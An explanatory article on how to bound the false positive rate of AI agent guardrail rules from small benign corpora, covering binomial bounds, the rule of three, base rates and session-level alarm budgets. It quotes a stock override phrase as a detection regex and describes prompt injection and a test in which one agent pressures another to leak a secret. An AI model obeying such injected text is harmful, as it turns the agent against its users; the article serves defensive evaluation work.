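# Certifying the False Positive Rate of AI Guardrail Rules from a Small Set of Benign Samples

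## Guardrail rules, benign corpora and the claim of zero false positives

Guardrail rules are fixed tests, usually text patterns, that check what an AI agent reads and does, and flag or block anything that looks like an attack. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with software tools. It might search a mailbox, run a command or edit a file, then choose its next step based on the result. Security teams run several hundred of these rules together, and often add a new rule after it flags none of a few hundred harmless samples. That result may then be published as "zero false positives". Elementary statistics can mostly establish what it proves about false alarms in daily use, but no formula can establish whether the samples resemble real use.

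### What a rule inspects

An agent's traffic begins with the prompt, which is the user's request. The agent then calls a tool, adds the output to the text it is working from, decides on the next step, and calls another tool (Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*). Many agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions with optional scripts. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026, and point out that skills run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Each prompt, tool call, tool output or skill file that the rules inspect is an event, and all the events of one task make up a session.

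Inspection is necessary because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists README files, issue comments, error traces and fetched web pages among the texts that become instructions when an agent reads them. Anyone who can add text to one of these sources can try to steer the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

A simple rule against it looks for a stock phrase. Socket's *agent-threat-rules*, a package page for the open rule format Agent Threat Rules, shows a sample with this pattern:

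`(?i)ignore (?:all )?previous instructions`

The first element makes the match ignore capitalization, and the bracket makes the word "all" optional. The rule fires on any event that contains the phrase. Suppose the agent is sorting office mail and opens a message that reads "Please ignore previous instructions about parking, the garage has reopened." The rule fires on that too. This is a false positive, which means that a rule fired on a harmless event. In the deployments that Liu considers, the software then either drops the tool output or stops the task and asks a human, and the user loses the task either way.

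Harmless text of this kind is common. Liu and Chen's team examined false alarms from Skill Scanner, a pattern-based tool from Cisco, and found that it flagged Python's ordinary `re.compile()` function as code injection and a routine command for clearing a Docker cache as destructive. More elaborate rules also raise false alarms. One scanner that *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) evaluates has "chain rules", which fire on combinations such as access to a secret together with network communication. A legitimate skill that reads its own API key and calls its own service triggers such a rule. In a published scan of a library of research skills, *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) traces 28 of 34 critical findings to three rules of this type, and its maintainers classify the pattern as a systematic false positive.

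### How a rule enters a collection

Whoever writes a rule usually supplies its first tests. In the sample above, the rule must fire on the positive example, a sentence that asks for the system prompt after the stock phrase, but not on the negative example, "Please ignore the typo in my previous message". Gus, in *I Wrote 177 Security Detection Rules for AI Agent Threats*, describes the same arrangement for the scanner Aguara, with about 700 such examples run automatically every time the code changes.

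These examples show that the pattern does what its author meant. They don't show how often it misfires, because the author chose the negative examples from harmless sentences that came to mind. When Gus ran the rules on more than 50,000 real skill files, the supply-chain rules fired on `npm install`, which appears in nearly every JavaScript project's README, the credential rules fired on placeholders such as `${API_KEY}`, and the external-download rules fired on license links.

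The team therefore also runs every candidate rule on a benign corpus, a set of harmless samples. The test a rule must pass to enter the collection is called the gate, and it usually requires that the rule never fire on the benign corpus. This practice is older than AI agents. *Developing sigma rules with chainsaw* (2022), a guide to writing rules for Windows event logs, has rule writers run each rule on logs that contain the attack and then on logs known to be clean. SigmaHQ, the project behind the widely used Sigma format for log rules, automates this with its *goodlog tests*, which run proposed rules against a baseline of harmless logs and keep a file of known false positives.

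Benign corpora for agents come from quite different sources. Liu replayed the correct tool calls of a public agent benchmark, with no attacker or language model involved, to produce 339 tool outputs that are harmless by construction. Liu and Chen's team drew 150 benign skills from those on which their own patterns had not fired, and two researchers checked each one. The checking makes the labels trustworthy, but the filtering removed the harmless skills that look most like attacks, so any similar rule will have a misleadingly low false positive rate on this corpus.

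### Patterns, classifiers and thresholds

Some guardrails use a trained classifier instead of a pattern. A classifier is a model that gives each event a score and flags the event if the score passes a threshold. GitHub Next's *Canary*, an experimental gate for agent systems, is trying out a classifier for its first check because regular expressions (the notation of the pattern above) were too brittle and produced too many false positives. Classifiers also produce false positives. Liu tested fifteen of them at their default threshold of 0.5, and the share of harmless tool outputs they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. One of them, PIGuard, gave the output "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00.

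*SkillsMetric* (2026) computes a risk score for each skill by static analysis, which examines the files without running them, and flags every skill that scores above 25 points.

The same statistical calculations apply to a pattern and to a classifier with a fixed threshold, because each either fires on an event or does not. However, the data used to set the threshold cannot also serve as an independent test. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold so that at most 1% of 100 randomly sampled benign queries raise an alarm, which makes those queries part of the detector's development, like sentences that an author consults while editing a pattern.

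### False positive rate and precision

The false positive rate is the share of harmless events on which a rule fires. Precision has a different denominator, since it is the share of the rule's firings that are real attacks. Suppose a rule fires on 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, and somebody measures it on a balanced test set and again over a day of traffic in which attacks are rare.

| | Test set | One day of traffic |
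|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 300 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 300 | 100,000 |
| Firings on attacks | 270 | 9 |
| Firings on harmless events | 3 | 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |

The rule is the same in both columns. Its precision is much lower in the traffic because harmless events outnumber attacks there by ten thousand to one, whereas the test set held equal numbers. A tester could raise the test-set precision to 99.9% by using 3,000 attacks instead of 300, without changing the rule. Precision on a test set therefore depends on the tester's choice of mixture about as much as on the rule, and nobody can calculate the false positive rate from it without the underlying counts. Gus's figure of about 82% precision for Aguara has this limitation.

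Published results show the same gap. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, flagged 250 of 270 malicious skills and none of 270 benign ones, which gives 100% precision. The 95% interval it reports for the false positive rate extends to 1.4%. Liu and Chen's team confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 in the registries they studied. If SkillFortify's true false positive rate were 1%, which is within the interval, it would raise about 980 false alarms and 145 correct ones on those registries, a precision of about 13%. This is only an illustration, since SkillFortify's true rate may be far lower. Liu and colleagues measured the precision of Cisco's Skill Scanner at no more than 1.1%, even assuming that it caught every malicious skill.

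The vocabulary is a trap of its own. *Detection Rule Testing SOP*, a procedure for security teams, sets a target "False Positive Rate" below 5% per rule and measures it as false alerts divided by all alerts. That quantity is one minus precision. For the traffic in the table it comes to 99.1%, while the false positive rate in the sense used here is 1%. A third number that often passes for a false positive rate is the plain flag rate. SkillsMetric flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real skills, but nobody had labelled those skills as harmless or malicious, so the figure mixes false alarms with whatever attacks were among them. (Manual review of the highest scores turned up mostly legitimate security tools.)

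### The binomial model

A text pattern always gives the same result for the same event. The randomness comes from sampling, because the tester draws only a few hundred of the enormous number of harmless events an agent might meet. If the rule fires on a share p of all harmless events, then it fires on a randomly drawn harmless event with probability p and does not fire with probability 1 − p.

Now let the tester draw n events, each independently of the others, and count the firings K. The count then follows the binomial distribution:

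P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples trigger the rule. If the gate allows no false positives, a rule passes only when k = 0, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, the probability that the rule fires on none of the n samples. A rule that fires on one harmless event in a hundred has less than a 1% chance of passing a gate of 500 samples. A rule that fires on one in a thousand has about a 61% chance of passing, and it would raise about 100 false alarms over the day of traffic in the table.

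The formula also covers gates that allow a false positive. A detector whose actual false positive rate is 3%, tested on 100 harmless samples, has roughly a one in five chance of firing at most once and so appearing to meet a 1% limit.

The model depends on conditions that a tester can break without noticing. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which deals with software for detecting machine-written text, lists them for the same kind of test: the tester must fix the detector and the number of samples before looking at any outcome, use samples that played no part in building the detector, and draw them independently from one population. According to the paper, shared authorship or prompts with a common origin can invalidate the model. The skills that call their own service with their own key all set off the same rule, but this does no harm if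 the tester draws each skill separately from the whole population. If 50 of the 500 samples are variants of a single template, however, the rule will probably fire on all 50 or on none, so they carry little more information than one sample would.

### What a 95 percent upper bound promises

Testing a rule on n harmless samples gives K, the number of false positives, but not p, the rule's true false positive rate. The tester uses n and K to compute an upper bound on p. The "95 percent" describes how the method performs over many tests. If a thousand teams each drew their own 500 harmless samples and tested the same rule, p would be the same for all of them, but their bounds would vary with the samples they drew. The method guarantees that, on average, no more than 50 of the teams would get a bound below p.

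A team cannot tell from its own data whether it is among the unlucky ones. It also cannot say that the rule's false positive rate has a 95% probability of lying under the bound, because that would require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, and the method makes none. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* adds that the bound does not predict zero errors in use. It is a ceiling on the rate, not an estimate of it. If a rule raises no false positives on 500 benign samples, it gets the same bound whether it would never misfire in a million events or misfires occasionally and happened not to during the test.

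### What "zero in 500" leaves open

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication that such events can still happen. Similarly, a guardrail rule that flagged none of 500 harmless samples can still produce false positives, and the question is how high its false positive rate could be.

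A rule also runs alongside others. The scanner in *SkillGate* (2026) applies 530 patterns to each skill file, and a harmless file passes this stage without being flagged only if none of them matches. If several hundred rules have each separately scored "zero in 500", what can we conclude about the share of harmless events on which at least one rule fires?

The 500 samples may not resemble what the agent will meet. SkillFortify's benign skills came from a generator designed to produce nothing malicious. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* acknowledges that real installations would be a harder test, because legitimate skills there routinely start interpreters and access the network.

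## Choosing which rate to certify and how low it must be

Whether "zero in 500" is good enough depends on how many false positives the agents' users can put up with. The organization has to choose that limit because it can't be derived from statistics. The choice depends on what the team counts, whether it counts one rule or all of them together, and what happens to the user when a rule fires.

Suppose a company runs 400 guardrail rules. Its security team tested them on 500 benign samples, and none of the rules fired. The company's agents produce 300,000 events a day, in 10,000 sessions of 30 events each. Nearly all of the events are harmless.

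### From tolerable harm to a target rate

Suppose that every firing blocks the event and that the user's task then fails. The company decides it can live with 30 wrongful blocks a day, perhaps because its support desk can sort out that many. This is its alarm budget. Dividing it by the traffic gives the target:

30 / 300,000 = 0.0001 = 0.01% of events

The test falls well short of proving this. With no firings in 500 samples, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 0.6%. At 300,000 events a day, that allows up to about 1,800 wrongful blocks a day, sixty times the company's budget of 30. The true number could be five a day or none, but the test doesn't show that it is below 30.

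The budget covers all 400 rules together, because a user whose task has stopped doesn't care which rule stopped it. If the team gave each rule a target of 0.01%, and the rules fired on different events, the collection could block 4% of harmless events, or 12,000 a day. Each rule's rate is still worth knowing, mostly so the team can find which rule to repair.

### Events, sessions and user-days

The company set its false positive budget per event, but its users care about whole tasks. If one blocked event stops the task, a 30-event task fails when the rule fires on any one of its events. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) defines the unit of an alarm test as the task, request or trajectory "on which an alarm consumes budget", and derives how the rate grows from one unit to the next.

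Let p be the collection's false positive rate per event. If the T events in a session are independent, the rules stay silent on all of them with probability (1 − p)^T, just as with the samples of a gate, so the chance of at least one false positive in the session is

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.6% and T = 30, this comes to about 16.5%, or one harmless session in six. If each user runs ten sessions a day, the same formula with T = 300 gives the share of user-days with at least one false positive.

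| Unit | Units per day | At 0.01% per event | At 0.6% per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 300,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Session (30 events) | 10,000 | 0.3% | 16.5% |
| User-day (300 events) | 1,000 | 3% | 84% |

A small per-event rate can therefore mean that most people lose a task on most days. The risk also grows with session length. At 0.6% per event, a session of 100 events has a 45% chance of at least one false positive, so the longest tasks, on which the user has probably spent the most, are the most likely to fail.

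Collecting more events does not fix a badly chosen unit. Gao points out that a detector with a 5% false positive rate per event has a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten independent events, and a larger test set would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Liu reports both the rate per tool output and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output.

### When firings cluster

Events in one session are rarely independent. An agent may read the same file four times, or its whole task may involve a subject that a rule looks for, such as writing a report on phishing. The rule's firings then cluster, so fewer sessions contain a firing than if the events were independent.

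Gao gives limits that hold however the firings cluster. The session rate is between p and T times p, capped at 100%. In the running example, 1,800 false positives a day could affect as few as 60 sessions (0.6%), if every event in those sessions fires, or as many as 1,800 (18%), if each falls in a different session. If events fire independently, about 1,650 sessions are affected, so at rates this low the simple formula is already close to the worst case. A team can set a target that holds under any clustering by dividing the session rate it will tolerate by the average number of events per session. For 1% of sessions, the target is 0.033% of events.

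How much clustering helps in practice has to be measured. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another for a secret, such as a deploy token, for up to 20 rounds. A small classifier read the second agent's internal activations before each reply and flagged the calls where it seemed about to give in. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in benign control episodes. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have contained at least one. The actual share was 59%, so a system that halts the agent at every flag would still have interrupted more than half of them.

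Tightening the threshold means catching fewer leaks. The original threshold caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. When Raghav chose a threshold at which only about one in twenty non-leaking episodes had a flag, it caught 26% of the leaking episodes. Even that figure is probably too high, because Raghav picked the threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off.

Clustering also affects who bears the harm. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of harmless cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving Slack, the messaging service. These percentages come from only two false alarms, so they illustrate the problem more than they measure it. Thirty wrongful blocks a day are a nuisance when spread over 1,000 people, but they would make the agent useless to three security engineers who received all of them. A company that cares about this has to limit the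 false positive rate for each group of users as well as the average rate.

A tester can avoid assumptions about clustering by sampling whole sessions and counting those in which the rule fires. But the sample size is then the number of sessions, and the 500 events in the running example would fill fewer than 17.

### What share of the alarms could be real

The budget so far accounts only for harm to users, but if a person has to review the alarms, the share that are real also matters. Suppose the company's agents meet three attacks a day, each consisting of one event, and the rules catch all three. With 30 false positives a day, 3 of 33 alarms are real, or 9%. With 1,800 false positives, 3 of 1,803 are real, or about 0.17%. With none, every alarm is real. The test on 500 samples is compatible with all three cases. Better detection would barely change these shares, because three attacks a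 day can produce at most three real alarms.

Security researchers have known this argument since at least 2000, when Axelsson applied it to software that monitors computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and raises a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000 produces about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it raises a false alarm on one benign event in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% when the false positive rate is one in 100,000.

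Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events. That limit depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also assumed that each intrusion leaves ten records, a figure from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. He admitted that fixing every event at ten records somewhat avoided the question of the proper unit, which he left to future work.

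Later measurements partly support the argument. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analyzed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing center over four years. The center's security staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them related to a successful attack. But at least 27% came from failed attacks. For an agent guardrail, an alert on a failed attack is correct, and perhaps the best kind, so the 0.01% understates the share of correct alerts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

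Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 analysts and managers from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's alarms. None called false positives a major issue, but five complained about large volumes of unfiltered and uncorrelated alerts, which suggests that the strain comes from handling each alert separately. The sample was small and recruited largely through contacts and referrals, so it can't settle the matter. The finding also may not apply to guardrail users, because triage is part of the interviewees' job, whereas a user whose task has stopped has other work to do.

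Grouping firings by session can help a lot if they cluster. If all 1,800 false positives fall in 60 sessions and the reviewer sees one case per session, the day's work shrinks to 63 cases. Three of those are real, which raises the share of real cases from 0.17% to about 5%. If the firings are independent, the reviewer still has about 1,650 cases, so grouping barely reduces the work. A defender can also wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

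Adding a second check can lower the false positive rate further. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for its coding agent in which a slower review looks only at the actions that a fast filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the review cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases.

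Axelsson's arithmetic still applies, because grouping changes the unit and a second check lowers p, and the team can put both into the same calculation. Magonia's *Determining an Acceptable False Positive Rate for Your SOC* turns it into a procedure with two limits. The first is how many alarms the reviewers can handle. Two reviewers with six hours each for alarms, at five minutes an alarm, can clear 144 a day. Three of those are real, which leaves room for 141 false positives, or 0.047% of events. The second is how many false positives the reviewers will tolerate before they stop taking alarms seriously. If at least one alarm in ten must be real, three real alarms a day allow at most 27 false positives, or 0.009% of events. The lower limit applies, which here is the second, and it is almost the same rate as the budget for wrongful blocks.

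### Blocking, asking and logging

The same false positive can make a user lose an afternoon's work or just add a line to a log, depending on how the guardrail responds. Google's practice with bug-finding tools is a useful precedent. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), a check that breaks the build, which stops the programmer from continuing, must never flag correct code. A check that only comments during code review may be wrong up to 10% of the time, and the team switches off an analyzer that exceeds this limit until its author improves it.

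Google's 10% standard cannot be applied directly to guardrail rules, though. It limits the share of warnings on which programmers take no action, and bugs are common. With only three attacks a day, a rule collection would meet the same standard only if it raised false positives on at most one event in 900,000.

The harm from a false positive also depends on how the surrounding software handles a block. Anthropic says a rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem if every false positive ended the session. With 30 independent events per session, about 11% of sessions would end this way. In Anthropic's system, the agent instead receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, and the system calls in a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Since a false positive then leads to one retry, the company can reasonably set a looser target.

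Asking the user to approve an action instead of blocking it works less well than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it offers an automatic alternative, and the testers were not risking their own projects. The trend over a session is more informative than the overall rate, as testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If that holds generally, each needless prompt makes the user slightly worse at judging the next one, so rules that ask also need a limit on their false positive rate.

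A much higher false positive rate is tolerable for rules that only log and never block. The team may accept 1,800 false log entries a day, especially if it groups them by session, and in that case the test on 500 samples is enough. The company could run all 400 rules in log-only mode while it gathers the evidence that blocking requires. If it later let 40 of them block, the 0.01% target would apply to those 40 together, and the other 360 would have a separate, looser target.

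### Why the claim comes before the test

A tester who has not fixed the unit beforehand can nearly always find one that makes the rules look better. In the running example, the team ran each of 400 rules on each of 500 samples, so it could truthfully report "no false positives in 200,000 checks". That describes the same test as "no false positives in 500 samples" but sounds far stronger. Users encounter events rather than individual rule checks, and the team sampled only 500 events.

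A team could also choose the confidence level after seeing the result. The same 500 samples, with no false positives, give an upper bound of about 0.46% at 90 percent confidence and 0.92% at 99 percent, so a team with a target of 0.5% would pass at the 90 percent level but not at 99 percent.

The team should therefore write out the full claim before running any rules. For the company, it might read: "On harmless events from our agents, the blocking rules together fire on at most 0.01% of events, at 95 percent confidence." The team also has to define "harmless", because of the benign triggers. If the company's own security staff ask an agent to scan the network and a rule blocks the scan, the rule has matched what its author intended, but the block is a false positive under this claim because it stopped a legitimate task.

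Keeping such a commitment can mean reporting no result, as Gao's tests show. For one benchmark, Gao had required at least 40 cases with unsafe behavior, got 38, and labelled the evidence insufficient instead of adding two more. Another benchmark had only 23 independent harmless units for setting the alarm threshold, too few to certify even a 10% limit. The rules fixed in advance allowed no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao recorded this as an abstention, although it could have been reported as zero false positives.

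## What zero false positives in n samples proves

A written claim such as "at most 0.01% of events" sets a limit on the false positive rate, and the test gives an upper bound to compare with that limit. If the rule never fires on 500 benign samples, the upper bound is 0.6%, the figure used so far.

### From a clean test to 3/n

Under the binomial model, a rule with false positive rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of a clean test on n samples. For n = 500, that chance is 22% at a rate of 0.3% and 0.7% at a rate of 1%. Somewhere between those rates lies the one at which the chance is exactly 5%, and the tester solves for it:

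(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 500, this gives an upper bound of 0.597% on the false positive rate. A rule with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing zero false positives in 500 samples, which is the basis for the 95% guarantee.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is roughly 2.996/n, or 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is simple enough to use without a calculator. It errs on the safe side because 3/n is always slightly above the exact bound.

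| Samples, no firings | Exact bound | 3/n | Wrongful blocks a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% | 14,850 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 8,850 |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 2,990 |
| 500 | 0.597% | 0.600% | 1,790 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 900 |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% | 300 |

The last column assumes the company's 300,000 events a day. Samples of 59, 299 and 2,995 are the smallest that bring the bound below 5%, 1% and 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* derives the 2,995 figure for false alerts about machine-written text. With 2,995 clean samples, the bound is still ten times the company's target of 0.01%.

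Doctors know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne proposes a slightly corrected formula, 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value for any n of three or more. A tester with a computer may as well use the exact formula.

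### When the rule has fired

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If the rule fired K times, the tester looks for the rate at which K or fewer firings would have a 5% probability:

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, K

With K = 0, only the first term remains, so the equation is the one solved above. With K = 1 and n = 500, the solution is 0.945%. At that rate, the chance that the rule never fires is 0.87% and the chance that it fires exactly once is 4.13%, which add up to 5%.

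The solution is always the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and n − K, though there is generally no short formula for it when K is above zero. Beta distributions are a standard family of probability distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. In a spreadsheet, `=BETA.INV(0.95, K+1, n-K)` computes this percentile.

| Firings in 500 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
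|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.597% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.945% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.254% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.543% |

Each firing adds 0.2 percentage points to the observed rate but about 0.3 to the bound. The evidence for a rule that fired once is only somewhat weaker than for a rule that never fired, even though a gate that requires zero firings admits only the latter.

The bound also moves unevenly as samples come in. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses the method to bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. In one run, the model gave four harmful replies, and the bounds jumped as those replies appeared.

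### One-sided and two-sided limits

The bounds so far are one-sided, which means that the whole 5% error allowance goes to the risk of setting the ceiling too low. A two-sided 95% interval also has a floor, and it gives each end 2.5%. After a clean test the floor is zero and the ceiling is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Since ln 0.025 is −3.689, the two-sided bound is roughly 3.7/n. For 500 samples it is 0.735%, almost a quarter higher than the one-sided bound of 0.597% from the same data at the same stated confidence.

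A claim that the false positive rate is at most some value needs only the one-sided bound, but published figures are often two-sided. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a detector for poisoned entries in an agent's long-term memory that raised no false alarms on 1,000 benign entries, and gives a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.004. That upper limit matches the two-sided limit of 0.368%, since the one-sided limit of 0.299% would have rounded to 0.003. SkillFortify had no false positives on 270 benign skills, and its interval is also two-sided, extending to 1.4% rather than the one-sided bound of 1.1%.

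Papers that call their limit for the zero case "one-sided" do not all compute it the same way. Nazeri and colleagues use half the error allowance, which would give 3.7/n at 95 percent. A physics paper, *Optimal finite-copy readout of three-qubit entanglement with state retention* (2026), uses the full allowance, which gives 3.0/n. Both are valid upper limits, so a report should print the formula or the error allowance beside the number.

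Software defaults add to the confusion, since the Python library SciPy returns the two-sided interval by default. To get the one-sided bound, the tester has to write `binomtest(0, 500, alternative="less").proportion_ci(0.95, "exact")`. If a tool offers only two-sided intervals, the tester can use the upper end of the 90% interval, which is the one-sided 95% bound.

### Error bars that vanish at zero

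Most textbooks teach a simpler interval, based on the normal distribution. It takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts

1.96 · √(r · (1 − r) / n)

If the rule fired on no samples, r is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that zero false positives in five samples proves a rule never misfires. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned emergency physicians that these methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events, and added that such studies commonly report no interval.

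The normal interval is still unreliable when a rule has fired once. For one firing in 500 samples, it runs from −0.19% to 0.59%, and a false positive rate cannot be negative. Its upper end is also below the exact one-sided bound for a rule that never fired, so a tester who switched from the exact bound to the normal interval after the first firing would report a better result because of a false positive. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found the normal interval reliable, though not guaranteed, when sampling continued until about 30 events had occurred. A rule that fires 30 times on a benign corpus is unlikely to be a candidate for blocking.

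The bootstrap fails for a different reason. It repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. If all 500 original results are "did not fire", every new sample will contain only "did not fire" results, so even ten thousand repetitions produce another interval of width zero. The method cannot account for harmless events that the tester has not seen, which are the concern here.

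### What a concentration inequality costs

Some papers derive their limits from concentration inequalities, which are theorems about how far an observed average can differ from the true one. Because these theorems apply to far more than counts of firings, they usually give a looser limit. Gowda's paper includes two of them alongside the exact interval, which allows a direct comparison.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the observed and true false positive rates to √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)), where δ is the error allowance and N is the number of samples. Gowda calculates a limit of 9.6% for 200 samples and compares it with the exact bound of 0.4% for 1,000 samples. Part of that difference comes from the sample sizes, but at 1,000 samples the inequality still gives 4.3%, nearly twelve times the exact two-sided limit of 0.37%. The inequality is looser because it has to hold for any true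 rate, including rates near 50%, where random variation between samples is greatest. Halving its limit also takes four times as many samples, whereas halving the exact bound for a test with no false positives takes only twice as many.

The second, Bernstein's inequality, accounts for the smaller variation at low rates. Gowda applies it to a true rate of zero and a margin of one percentage point, and gets an error probability of about 0.45 through an arithmetic error. The exponent should be −15, not −1.5, which makes the probability less than one in a million. The corrected figure cannot certify the detector either, because it assumes a true rate of zero, which the test was supposed to check. If the rate is treated as unknown, Bernstein's inequality shows that zero false positives in 1,000 samples would be less than 5% likely for any rate above about 0.79%. The exact one-sided bound is 0.299%.

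For a rule that either fires or doesn't, the inequality only gives a looser bound than the exact interval. Gowda also prefers the exact interval and reports only that for the experiments.

### Bayesian answers

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution of plausible false positive rates, which the exact bound does not require, and updates it with the data. The tester can then say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below some limit.

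A uniform prior treats every false positive rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible before testing. After n clean samples, it gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the exact bound for n + 1 samples. For 500 clean samples, the limit is 0.596%. Jovanovic and Levy used this result in 1997 to derive a Bayesian rule of three, 3/(n + 1). This agreement with the exact bound is something of a coincidence, though. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) reports that only two of the common "non-informative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance, lead to the rule.

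The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives a limit of about 0.38% for the same 500 samples. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that related priors can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Normally the choice of prior soon matters little as data accumulate. With no firings, however, the data contain almost no information about how small the rate is, so the answer depends on the prior. Winkler and colleagues also object that these priors describe nobody's real beliefs, since they give even odds that the rate is above 50%. The objection applies to guardrail rules, because no rule author expects a new pattern to fire on most harmless events.

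They recommend an informative prior, one built from existing knowledge. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they assume a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. The limit then falls to 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure, and the difference comes entirely from the prior.

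A security team could justify such a prior for a guardrail rule using the measured false positive rates of comparable rules on its own live traffic. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) discuss a close parallel, the false positive rate of a new screening test for newborns. Before screening begins, they would ask the people who know the test best to consider how it works, how it did in early laboratory use, how similar tests have performed and how often people make mistakes in running it.

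Suppose these records justify a prior worth half a firing in 1,000 samples. Combining that prior with 500 clean samples gives a limit of about 0.13%. The prior would supply two-thirds of the evidence behind that limit, so its source matters more than the test. If the records cover only rules still in service, they omit rules the team withdrew for misfiring, and the prior is too favorable. The rule's author also has an interest in a low figure. Smith and colleagues suggest that when experts disagree, the analyst can report the result under each prior. In their case, three priors gave expected false positive rates from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 30,000 after the same 13,000 clean results.

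An informative prior works well for deciding which rules to test next or how many alarms to staff for. It is harder to defend in a certificate for outsiders, because they would have to accept the team's beliefs as well as its data.

### Is the exact bound too wide?

Statisticians have long criticized the exact intervals produced by the Clopper-Pearson method as too conservative. For small samples, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal-approximation interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) lists their paper among those making this criticism, but notes that practitioners still use exact intervals widely.

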